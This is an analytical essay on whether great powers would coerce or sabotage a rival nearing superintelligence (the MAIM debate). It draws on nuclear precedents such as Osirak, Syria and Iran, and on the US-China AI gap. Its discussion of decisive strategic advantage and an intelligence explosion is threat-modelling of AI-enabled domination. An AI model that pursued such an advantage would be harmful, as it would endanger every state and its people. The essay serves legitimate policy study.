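# Great-power competition over superintelligence, and the argument that a state near it would be made to stop or be treated as an enemy

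## The argument in outline and the terms it uses

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It does not exist yet, but the United States and China, which lead the world in AI, both have reason to ask what would happen if the other built it first. The coercion argument is one answer. It holds that a state close to superintelligence would frighten its rivals so much that they would press it to halt, and would treat it as an enemy if it refused. The argument has four premises:

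1. Rivals would believe that one state's sole possession of superintelligence threatened their survival.
2. They would rather act than wait.
3. They could see the project in time and stop it.
4. The threatened state would halt rather than fight.

The outcome depends on which premise fails. If rivals feel no threat, or would rather wait and copy the project, they leave it alone. If they want to act but cannot find or damage the project, they may turn to something worse than sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might then prefer outright war. If every other premise holds but the leading state is unwilling to halt, the two sides end up fighting.

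As of late 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from three private American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers are some months behind and work under closer state direction. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney treats each country as a single actor. He thinks this is somewhat accurate for China but a simplification for the United States, where many companies make key decisions independently. He expects Washington to exert more control if China began attacking American AI projects. Until then, a threat from Beijing to the US government would go to a government that was not running the project.

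Both countries also have nuclear weapons. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They add that American leaders risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that a state might take that risk again rather than let a rival gain a decisive lead.

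### Forecast and advice

The four premises can be used to predict what states will do, or to help argue for what they should do. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that brought the argument to wide attention, does both. It predicts that great powers would sabotage a rival's bid for sole control of superintelligence, and it recommends turning that expectation into a stable arrangement, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

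Delaney separates the two and assigns probabilities to the forecast. He gives about 70% to the claim that China would expect a sole American superintelligence to disempower it almost totally. If China did expect this, he gives 60% to it setting American AI development back by at least six months through sabotage. If that happened too, he gives 60% to the United States backing down rather than risking a world war. The product of these is about 25%. Delaney has no separate premise about seeing and stopping the project. He discusses detection when he asks what China would expect, and hardened or hidden data centres when he asks whether the United States would back down.

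These are one analyst's judgements, and the product depends heavily on them. Estimates of 80% at each step would give about 51%, and 50% at each step would give under 13%. The steps also depend on one another. As Delaney notes, China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate, so anyone who doubts that Washington would back down should probably also lower the estimate for Chinese sabotage.

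Evidence for the forecast has to come from what governments believe, what they can do to each other's data centres and how they behaved in comparable cases. Even if the forecast is correct, the advice still has to be compared with the alternatives. Delaney sketches three futures: sabotage that escalates to nuclear war, sabotage that leads to a long joint slowdown, and an American race to superintelligence that China does not resist. Which of them to risk depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how much one minds sharing the future with China.

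People who agree on the forecast can therefore want opposite things. Someone who prefers mutual sabotage to an American race might build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and might leave security loose enough for rivals to observe the work. Someone who prefers the race would instead harden the data centres and promise severe retaliation. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, also distinguished forecast from preference when he predicted that the American government would take charge of building superintelligence. In *IV. The Project* (2024) he called his main claim "not normative, but descriptive".

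### What the leading state would gain

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. A system that could do the desk work of both an accountant and a chemist would be on the way to qualifying. Superintelligence is well beyond that. It would outperform humans at nearly everything by the kind of margin that chess programs have at chess. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice.

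The step from one to the other might be short because of an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability caused by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. A workshop that uses its lathes to make better lathes is a slow, familiar version of this process. The speed matters to rival states because, as Shulman and Armstrong (2011) pointed out, a country only a few months behind could be many technological generations behind in weapons until its own explosion began.

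A first-mover advantage is whatever a state gains by reaching a technology before its rival. The United States had one between its first atomic test in 1945 and the first Soviet test in 1949. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder can get its way against every rival and keep that position. Four years of atomic monopoly did not give the United States such a lead, or if it did, the United States did not use it that way.

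Clear historical examples of a decisive advantage are hard to find. Katja Grace (2014) summarised the idea for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 7*, and one reader suggested the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru, where a few hundred men overthrew empires of millions. Others replied that disease, hostage-taking and local allies accounted for much of the Spanish success. The coercion argument does not require so complete a victory. Delaney's threshold is the fall of the Chinese Communist Party or the end of China as a great power. The argument also depends on whether Beijing expects such an outcome, and it could do so mistakenly.

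The leading state could promise to leave its rivals alone, but it would face a commitment problem, meaning that it could not believably promise not to use power it will have later. A borrower has the same problem if he will be out of reach of every court once he has the money. Delaney doubts that anything the United States said or did beforehand could bind it once it had a decisive advantage, because the usual forms of international pressure would no longer work on it.

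The fear can arise even if the leading state does not want domination. In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe, so they respond in kind. An American project begun only out of fear of a Chinese one could look to Beijing like a bid for supremacy. Hendrycks and Khoja go further and say that other states could consider the pursuit of dominance through superintelligence an act of war, which is the source of the term "enemy" in the coercion argument.

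### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. In 1981, for example, Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, which had not yet produced anything that could hurt Israel. A state makes a pre-emptive attack because it thinks a rival is about to strike. The usual example is Israel's attack on the Egyptian air force in June 1967, when Egyptian troops were massed in Sinai, although historians still argue about how close Egypt was to attacking.

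Writers on superintelligence often confuse "preventive" with "preemptive". *Superintelligence Strategy* described the sabotage it predicted as preventive. Later the same year Hendrycks and Khoja, defending the paper, called the sabotage "preemption" and kept "preventive war" for the larger conflict that might follow if it failed. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), write of "preemptive military intervention" against an American project. The blogger pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, does not distinguish the terms when describing the American hawks of the early Cold War, who wanted to strike the Soviet Union before it had a usable nuclear force. By the definitions above, all of these attacks are preventive, because the target is growing stronger and nobody supposes that it is about to attack.

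Most lawyers and governments are readier to accept a pre-emptive attack, against an enemy about to strike, than a preventive one, against an enemy that may be dangerous in a few years. A state considering a preventive attack usually has time for another round of talks, while one considering a pre-emptive attack may think it has only hours. Calling the bombing of a data centre "pre-emptive" therefore implies that it is urgent and legitimate, and both claims still have to be argued for.

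Hendrycks and Khoja say that powerful states would see a rival's sole access to superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence. If an intelligence explosion took only weeks, a rival might go from growing stronger to being able to disarm everyone else so quickly that the distinction would matter little. Most projections that Hendrycks and Khoja know of put the explosion at months to years, so the distinction still matters. True pre-emption could also come from the leading state, which might attack a would-be saboteur first if it expected sabotage within days.

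### Deterrence and compellence

Deterrence means using a threat to keep another state from starting something. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, give the standard case: during the Cold War each superpower could expect the other to destroy it in a second strike if it attacked, and the two never fought a total war. Compellence means using a threat to make another state stop or undo something it is already doing. In October 1962, for example, the United States used a naval blockade and the threat of an attack to make the Soviet Union remove missiles it had already put in Cuba. The United States also made concessions in return, including a pledge not to invade the island.

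The economist Thomas Schelling, who coined the word compellence in the 1960s, thought it was generally harder than deterrence. A state that gives in to deterrence carries on as before and can say it never meant to do the forbidden thing. Giving in to compellence means reversing course, often in public and by a deadline, and abandoning something already paid for.

MAIM is described as deterrence, but much of what the coercion argument describes is compellence, which means forcing a rival to stop something it is already doing. The companies have already built their data centres and are running the research. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute describes the regime as one in which states limit their own AI and use the threat of sabotage to "coerce" rivals into doing the same, a word that covers both deterrence and compellence. Hendrycks and Khoja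 identify a step that a threat might still deter as long as nobody has taken it, which is handing AI research over entirely to AI systems.

That would be a red line, a stated or understood limit whose crossing brings a response. Delaney thinks this one is blurred because research is automated gradually, so a state could advance in small steps without giving its rival an obvious moment to act. He also says vague lines can work. Nobody has published exactly what a Russian jet must do before a NATO country shoots it down, and he thinks Russia is more careful as a result. But here, if neither side can tell whether the leading state has already crossed the line, that state may not know whether its rival is telling it not to cross or to pull back.

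If a state complied with a demand to halt, the result would be a moratorium, meaning here an agreed or imposed halt to developing AI beyond some limit. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union observed a moratorium on nuclear tests from late 1958 until 1961. Lasting restraint depends heavily on verification, the means by which states check that others are keeping an agreement. Under their 1987 treaty, for example, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors into their missile sites.

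### From Bostrom to "Superintelligence Strategy"

The fear behind the argument predates it. The statistician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, and Shulman and Armstrong applied the idea to great powers in 2011. They reasoned that a lead of months might let one state safely disarm its nuclear-armed rivals, so governments would have strong reasons to race, but also to agree on limits if they could.

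The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the feared outcome a "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014), meaning enough technological and other superiority for complete world domination. In a passage that Carrigan (2023) quotes in *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*, Bostrom expected intelligence agencies to start watching researchers once prestigious scientists thought superintelligence might be near, and governments to nationalise any project that made real progress. Carrigan found this politically naive, partly because it overlooked how closely technology firms already worked with the national security establishment. Bostrom also considered war, and Rendall and colleagues cite the book for the point that states have fought preventive wars when they feared a rival was gaining a decisive advantage.

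Aschenbrenner took up the same fear in 2024, writing in *The Free World Must Prevail* that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage. He concluded that democracies had to win the race. Katzke and Futerman replied in January 2025 that such a race would be self-defeating because a rival that could not steal the results might intervene by force. A few weeks later, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which centres on intervention by rivals.

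Changes in the technology after Bostrom's book made the intervention easier to imagine. Bostrom wrote that AI research needed only a personal computer, and that some of the theory needed only pen and paper, so a government trying to stop all such work would have to watch many small projects. Hendrycks and Khoja describe frontier development that takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground, which leaves them where a rival can find and damage them.

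## How nuclear powers threatened rivals' weapons programmes

People who expect states to attack each other's data centres usually cite how states responded to each other's nuclear programmes. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, gives two precedents. After the Second World War the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. Neither proposal led to an attack, but Israel and the United States later bombed nuclear sites in Iraq, Syria and Iran, none of which had nuclear weapons.

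### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

Russell's proposal was closer to the coercion argument than a plain first strike would have been. Between 1945 and 1948 he argued that the Western powers should use the American atomic monopoly to press the Soviet Union to accept international control of atomic weapons, and should go to war if it refused. He thought Moscow would probably give in. He later denied having advocated this threat, then admitted it in a 1959 BBC interview, adding that a threat was no use unless one was prepared to have the bluff called.

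No American president issued such an ultimatum. In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would control the raw materials and hold a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the controls were working, and no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and would not give up its veto, and by the end of the year the plan had effectively failed.

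Researchers disagree about why the Baruch Plan failed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, several of which discuss the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe blame rising Cold War tension, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues say Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and they expect rivals to take the same view of any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead.

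Meanwhile the Soviet Union, helped by its spies in the American project, built its own bomb and tested it in August 1949. The United States did not attack in the four years before that test, although the Soviet Union could not have replied with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union could still have replied with its army, which many Western planners thought could overrun much of western Europe, and the United States had only about 50 bombs in 1948. According to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, some influential Americans called for preventive strikes in the 1950s, but by then the Soviet Union had the bomb, and they too failed to persuade a president.

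### China in the 1960s

President Kennedy was deeply worried about a Chinese bomb. According to Fuhrmann, his officials considered options including hitting the nuclear facilities with tactical nuclear weapons and sending in Taiwanese saboteurs. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about stopping the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest. A State Department study in spring 1964 concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power in Asia enough to justify the political and military risks of an attack. That September President Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test than attack it without provocation. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October 1964.

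The United States held back partly because of the consequences of an attack, and partly because US officials had come to see the threat as smaller than Kennedy had feared. The second reason bears directly on the coercion argument's first premise, because officials who had called a Chinese bomb intolerable concluded within about a year that they could accept one.

Five years later the Soviet Union was considering the same attack. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought on their border in March 1969, and in August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked a State Department official over lunch how the United States would react if Moscow struck China's nuclear sites. The Nixon administration said publicly that a wider war would deeply concern it. China by then had a few nuclear weapons and had tested a hydrogen bomb. The Chinese leadership took the danger seriously enough to leave Beijing for a time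 that autumn. It agreed to border talks but kept its nuclear programme.

In both years, the state considering an attack began by asking the other superpower for help or consent. Fuhrmann describes other such requests. In 1977 Israel asked Iran about striking Iraqi nuclear sites together, and in the same decade the Soviet Union asked the United States to help it attack a South African plant. After 1981 Libya looked for partners to bomb Dimona, Israel's main nuclear facility. The states approached all refused or showed no interest, and of those that had asked, only Israel later attacked.

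### Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad that France had supplied for peaceful use and that international inspectors were monitoring. Prime Minister Menachem Begin defended the raid, saying it had prevented another Holocaust. Under his policy, which became known as the Begin doctrine, Israel would not let states seeking its elimination develop weapons of mass destruction (*Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability*, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025).

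Whether the raid slowed Iraq down is still in dispute. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and found that the raid set off a covert weapons programme where none had existed, but also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief from the same year, she adds that Iraq intended Osirak to teach its scientists what they would need to know if it later acquired a more suitable reactor without inspectors, not to make plutonium for weapons.

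After the raid, Saddam Hussein committed to ten times as many scientists and ten times as much money at Tuwaitha, the main nuclear site, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*. The programme was badly run, but Iraq was on the verge of building a bomb when the Gulf War interrupted it in 1991. On this account, the raid left Israel facing a larger and better-hidden programme within ten years. A defender of the raid can reply that Saddam might well have started a weapons programme in the 1980s anyway, since he was fighting Iran and already acquiring the know-how. If so, closing the plutonium route delayed an Iraqi bomb. The Iraqi sources weaken that reply but do not rule it out, because they cannot show what he would have done without the raid.

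In 2007 Israel asked President George W. Bush to bomb a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help. Bush declined because he expected "severe blowback", so Israel bombed the reactor in September. The Syrian government bulldozed the ruins and did not retaliate. Few leaders condemned the attack, and Syria is not known to have built another reactor.

Braut-Hegghammer argues that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target's nuclear programme is. A state with little nuclear infrastructure may find rebuilding too expensive and may struggle to find a foreign supplier, but a state that can already produce its own bomb material can rebuild faster, and an attack gives it a new reason to want a bomb. In 2011 she named Iran as a country that an attack could bring closer to a weapon.

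Of the 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007, those made in peacetime delayed the target's programme slightly. Wartime attacks had less effect, because the bombs missed or the attacker did not know where the important sites were. The attacks that worked came well before the target was close to a weapon, which is also when an attack is hardest to defend in law, because the danger is still distant.

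### Iran since June 2025

Iran's programme was much more advanced than Iraq's or Syria's had been. Before the attacks, Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from the 90% that weapons need. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* reported that Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), said the stock could make up to ten bombs. But American officials maintained that Iran had not resumed work on a weapon since 2003, while Israeli intelligence was growing more alarmed, according to CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement*.

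In theory, a state that is close to having a bomb might be safer, because an attack could push it to build one quickly. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) points out that such a state might also be a more tempting target. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran over 12 days. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except a newly declared one at Isfahan, which inspectors have never seen, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

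President Trump said the strikes had obliterated the programme. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked again, and Trump said a main reason was to keep Iran from getting a bomb. Iran struck targets in the Gulf states and closed the Strait of Hormuz, which Fuhrmann had raised years earlier as a possible consequence. By June, Hussain (2026), in *No victory, no defeat*, put the toll at thousands of people dead and hundreds of billions lost.

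A ceasefire in April led to a memorandum that both presidents signed on 17 June. The Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* (2026) sets out its terms. Iran repeated its promise never to develop nuclear weapons and agreed in principle to dilute its enriched uranium under inspection. The United States promised to lift all sanctions. The two sides left further enrichment to a final deal, which they were to negotiate within 60 days. Fighting broke out again about two weeks after the peace announcement. By mid-November the United States was relying on a naval blockade to force concessions that bombing had not produced.

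On 5 December the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said the two campaigns would ensure that Iran never had a nuclear weapon, according to the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh (2026). The best evidence for this claim comes from Grossi, who told the Security Council in late October that the IAEA had seen no repair or rebuilding at the damaged sites since June 2025, the Egyptian news site El Balad (2026) reported. That interruption is already longer than the Defense Intelligence Agency expected in an early assessment, which put the delay to a possible weapon at under six months.

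But Grossi was describing the damaged sites, and the doubts are about what Iran has elsewhere. The IAEA has not been able to check the uranium since the first strikes, and it does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is. Two officials cited in Khaleej Times' *Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026) said that, according to intelligence reports, much of the uranium was deep inside a fortified mountain near Natanz. A European official briefed by his country's intelligence service said the war had "worsened the nuclear problem rather than solving it". The Russian outlet The Insider (2026) reported that on 12 November the Assembly of Experts, a senior clerical body, urged Iran's leaders to consider leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

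It is too soon to say whether Iran will follow Iraq's path. The attacks have kept large, known plants out of use for well over a year, but they have left outsiders knowing much less about the rest of the programme. They have not yet secured a lasting Iranian agreement to stop. The war also hurt the attacker's government at home. JNS's *Trump wants 'real deal' with Tehran that is 'acceptable to me'* (2026) reported that Vice President Vance wrote that the war was the reason the Republicans lost the Senate in November.

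### When states attack

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) collected the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. An attack, or serious consideration of one, was more likely when the two states had already fought each other, when the state seeking the bomb was highly autocratic, and when the two had different foreign policy goals. The effect of past fighting was strong (a coefficient of 2.8 with a standard error of 1.0). In 2020 another team reproduced this figure from the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but does not test whether the result would hold under a different model.

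Fuhrmann and Kreps found no sign that fear of retaliation or foreign condemnation held states back. Fuhrmann's own case histories seem to conflict with this. He says the prospect of severe military consequences helped to dissuade the United States from bombing China and North Korea, and that India dropped plans to bomb a Pakistani enrichment plant partly because it feared condemnation. The findings may be compatible because the data set includes plans as well as raids, so it still includes governments that planned an attack but were then deterred.

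| Target | What it could do in reply | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Invade western Europe | No attack; first test in 1949 |
| China, 1963–64 | Fight a large land war in Asia | No attack; first test in 1964 |
| China, 1969 | Use a small nuclear arsenal or a very large army | No attack; programme continued |
| Iraq, 1981 | Little, while at war with Iran | Reactor destroyed; secret programme followed |
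| Pakistan, 1982–87 | Bomb Indian nuclear sites | India planned a raid and called it off |
| North Korea, 1994 | Shell Seoul | Temporary deal; first test in 2006 |
| Syria, 2007 | Fire missiles at Israel | Reactor destroyed; no reply |
| Iran, 2025–26 | Fire missiles and drones, close the Strait of Hormuz | Plants badly damaged; conflict unresolved |

Iran's case shows that a state can be attacked even if it is able to do a great deal of harm. But no state has started a war to destroy the nuclear programme of a country that already had the bomb. The nearest case is Iraq, which fired missiles at Dimona and missed in 1991, during a war that had begun for other reasons. Since the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, the closest match in the table to a contest between them is the Soviet Union's decision in 1969 not to attack China's nuclear programme.

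The coercion argument also differs from most of these cases, in which a stronger state threatened a weaker one that was trying to catch up. Under the argument, the state that is behind would threaten the one ahead. Egypt was one of the few states in that position, and it planned to destroy Dimona during the 1967 crisis but did not. The Soviet Union of the late 1940s is a more important example, because it faced a hostile power that alone had the most destructive weapon ever made. It had no good way of reaching the American laboratories and did not threaten them. Instead, it concentrated on ending the monopoly by building its own bomb. This does not settle what Beijing would do, because China today could at least attempt a cyberattack or a missile strike on an American data centre.

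Fuhrmann notes that every strike on a state without nuclear weapons hit a non-democracy, even though many democracies explored or built the bomb. If that pattern carried over to AI, an American attack on a Chinese project would be more likely than a Chinese attack on an American one. But most of the attackers were democracies, and an authoritarian government might find a democracy's project at least as threatening as an autocracy's.

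Threats short of war sometimes stopped a programme. RAND's *Raising Costs to Nuclear Proliferators* (2025) describes how, in the 1970s, the United States pressed South Korea not to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium and pressed Taiwan to shut down a reactor. South Korea and Taiwan both depended on the United States for their defence, whereas the United States and China do not depend on each other in that way.

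### Where the analogy with AI breaks

Hatz finds that critics of the nuclear analogy tend to raise similar objections. They point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. They also note that AI is largely software, is built by private companies, and changes quickly and unpredictably. She thinks the comparison is still useful because it provides a vocabulary for strategy and warnings from failed policies, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Those uses don't require AI to closely resemble nuclear weapons, but predicting that states will attack AI projects because they attacked nuclear ones does, so the differences matter more here.

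A government can give up nuclear weapons and keep its power stations, but the AI system that worries a rival may also write software and run research for half the economy. Halting it would therefore do far more damage to the leading state's economy. Attacking it would also do more harm to civilians than the Osirak raid, which killed ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian. That might deter an attacker, though states have attacked officially civilian nuclear sites before, including Osirak itself and the power station at Bushehr, which Iraq bombed repeatedly in the 1980s.

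It was also easier to tell when a state had built a bomb. Inspectors could weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, and a test explosion showed that a state had succeeded. China's test in 1964 ended the American debate about stopping the first Chinese bomb. No single event would show that a company had built superintelligence, so a rival might attack too early, or keep planning an attack after it was too late to matter. Nothing has yet demonstrated the danger of AI as Hiroshima demonstrated the danger of the bomb. Several works in Hatz's review note that governments agreed about the danger of the bomb after 1945 but do not yet agree about the danger of AI. A government that doubts superintelligence is possible has little reason to risk a war over it.

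Company ownership complicates both the threat and the attack. Iraq and Syria each had one government programme built around one essential reactor. The United States has several leading AI companies with many data centres, and destroying one company's project might only put another in the lead. Trained models are also easy to copy. Sastry and colleagues, whom Hatz cites, observe that nuclear technology has no direct parallel to the release of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Iran's uranium was portable enough for inspectors to lose track of it, and a copy of a model's weights would be far easier to move. To stop a leading American project, an attacker would probably have to keep destroying computing capacity at many sites, which would be much more like the long campaign against Iran than the single raid on Syria.

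## Whether the United States and China are in an AI arms race

Politicians and company leaders now call American and Chinese work on AI an arms race. How well that description fits affects the coercion argument. If a government does not think it is racing for superintelligence, it may not fear losing, which weakens the argument's first premise. The second premise is weaker if a government trails by only a few months, because it may then prefer catching up to attacking.

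### What makes a race an arms race

In 1958 the political scientist Samuel Huntington gave a much-used definition of an arms race as a steady, competitive growth in armaments by two states or coalitions in peacetime, driven by conflicting aims or mutual fear. On this definition the states must be rivals, and each must build weapons partly in response to the other. The naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914 meets all of these conditions. In 1909 Britain ordered eight new battleships, twice as many as some ministers wanted, because the Admiralty feared that Germany was speeding up its own programme.

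The United States and China are rivals, but companies build most of the AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with one another for customers and would still do so if China had no AI industry. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief describes Chinese companies as just as commercial, with ByteDance seeking users at home and Alibaba giving its models away to sell cloud computing. Some of the speed of AI development therefore comes from competition within each country, which an agreement between the two governments would not remove.

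Whether each side responds to the other is harder to judge. In Lewis Fry Richardson's interwar model of arms races, each side arms faster as the other's arsenal grows and slower as the burden of its own grows. The two governments do react to each other over chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and China is trying to make its own. According to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, China has in effect blocked imports of Nvidia's H200, which Washington had approved for sale, to push Chinese companies towards domestic chips. There is much less sign that China is matching the United States in total spending.

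Most scholars base their objection on the last part of the definition. Hatz found that they tend not to call the whole competition an arms race because AI has uses far beyond weapons, though they accept that the competition could include an arms race in military AI. This objection weakens as AI approaches superintelligence. A system that could design weapons and break into military networks would worry a rival's generals even if its owner mostly used it to write software.

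### Five contests under one name

RAND, an American research institute, published a list in July 2026 that separates the contests people have in mind. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, credits it to earlier work by Kahl and Mitre and by Predd. The five are:

1. developing AGI;
2. adopting AI across the national economy;
3. building and dominating the global AI ecosystem, so that other countries depend on one's products;
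4. applying AI in the armed forces and intelligence services;
5. avoiding a race to the bottom on safety that ends in a large-scale disaster.

Only the military contest is an arms race in Huntington's sense, and there are few public figures for it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. The usual claim about China came from Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, who warned a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. His company was selling AI services to the Pentagon at the time. The safety contest is of a different kind, because both countries can lose it and neither can win it by beating the other.

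The two countries lead in different parts of the AI industry. In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) divided the industry into eight layers and compared China with a group of countries built around the G7. They judged China dominant in critical raw materials and connected devices, and ahead in energy. They judged the G7 group dominant in semiconductors, cloud infrastructure and applications, and slightly ahead in communications networks. They rated the two sides equal on AI models.

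The two countries also seem to want different things. In written testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan said that DeepSeek and Alibaba also talk about reaching AGI, but Chinese policymakers and the industry as a whole care more about efficient models, adoption and putting AI into physical machines. He attributed this partly to Beijing's priorities and partly to a shortage of computing power and capital. A government with no interest in AGI would be hard to draw into a race, but one that only lacked chips might join as soon as it had them, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which kind they were dealing with.

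### How far behind the Chinese models are

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index of AI ability. On that index, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and the best Chinese model has trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. Those figures cover models released up to December 2025.

Later estimates of the gap range from about two months to eight, and both figures come from tests of one Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested it in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, it looked about two months behind. CAISI had fixed its tests in advance and included some it had never published, so a developer could not have prepared for those. DeepSeek's model matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 96% on one public mathematics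 contest, but scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language. CAISI's estimate is the better guide to general ability, because a public test on which both models score near the maximum cannot show how far apart they are.

Popularity rankings make the gap look smaller still. The Next Web (2026) reported Stanford University's finding that the gap had "collapsed to 2.7%". The figure comes from Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026, the top American model had 1,503 points and the top Chinese one had 1,464. A percentage means little on this scale because it has no natural zero, but a 39-point difference means that people would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. On CAISI's scale, GPT-5.5 had about 14 times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task. Both results can be right, since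 most questions people ask a chatbot are too easy to reveal the difference between the models.

The same split appeared in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that the model beat the best from Anthropic and OpenAI in Arena's test of building web pages. A week later, the British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, published their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had the models attack a simulated company network in 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached between 28 and 29. When asked to turn 41 known browser flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the American models did so about 20 times. The assessment covered only hacking, but that is closer than web design to what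 would frighten a rival government.

The gap had been closing even there. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), the British institute found that the leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind on narrow hacking tasks, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The open-weight models in this comparison were Chinese. New American chip controls may reverse the trend. The Hindustan Times article put the general gap at around six months but predicted that the controls would hurt, particularly at smaller companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, which are unprofitable and need a steady supply of new models to raise money.

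These comparisons all use models that outsiders can test. The coercion argument concerns a project that its owner might keep private, so the public record is only a rough guide to it.

### Chips and money

The United States has far more AI computing power than China. Of the AI computing capacity sold since 2022, 72% went to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Huawei, the main Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips.

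Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has the capacity of about 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of measurement. The estimate is based on satellite images of the cooling equipment, company statements and information about the chips. That is about 7% of the capacity of the largest data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei has plenty of electricity at Horinger, but Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* cites an estimate that Nvidia's newest chips are about 2.5 times as efficient, so a Chinese site with the same power supply would do about 40% as much computing.

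Epoch AI expects Horinger to grow by about three-quarters over the 18 months to early 2028. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for the largest single site has been doubling every seven months. If that pace held, the record would grow about sixfold over the same period.

China's total AI computing power is much less certain than the size of one building. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants tighter chip controls, estimates it at the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s in 2026 and 8.8 million in 2027, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling implies a total nearer 2 million at the end of 2025. The Institute for Progress's figures are higher partly because they are for later dates, and they also include about 1 million that Chinese companies rent from data centres abroad. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate is itself uncertain,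 ranging from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

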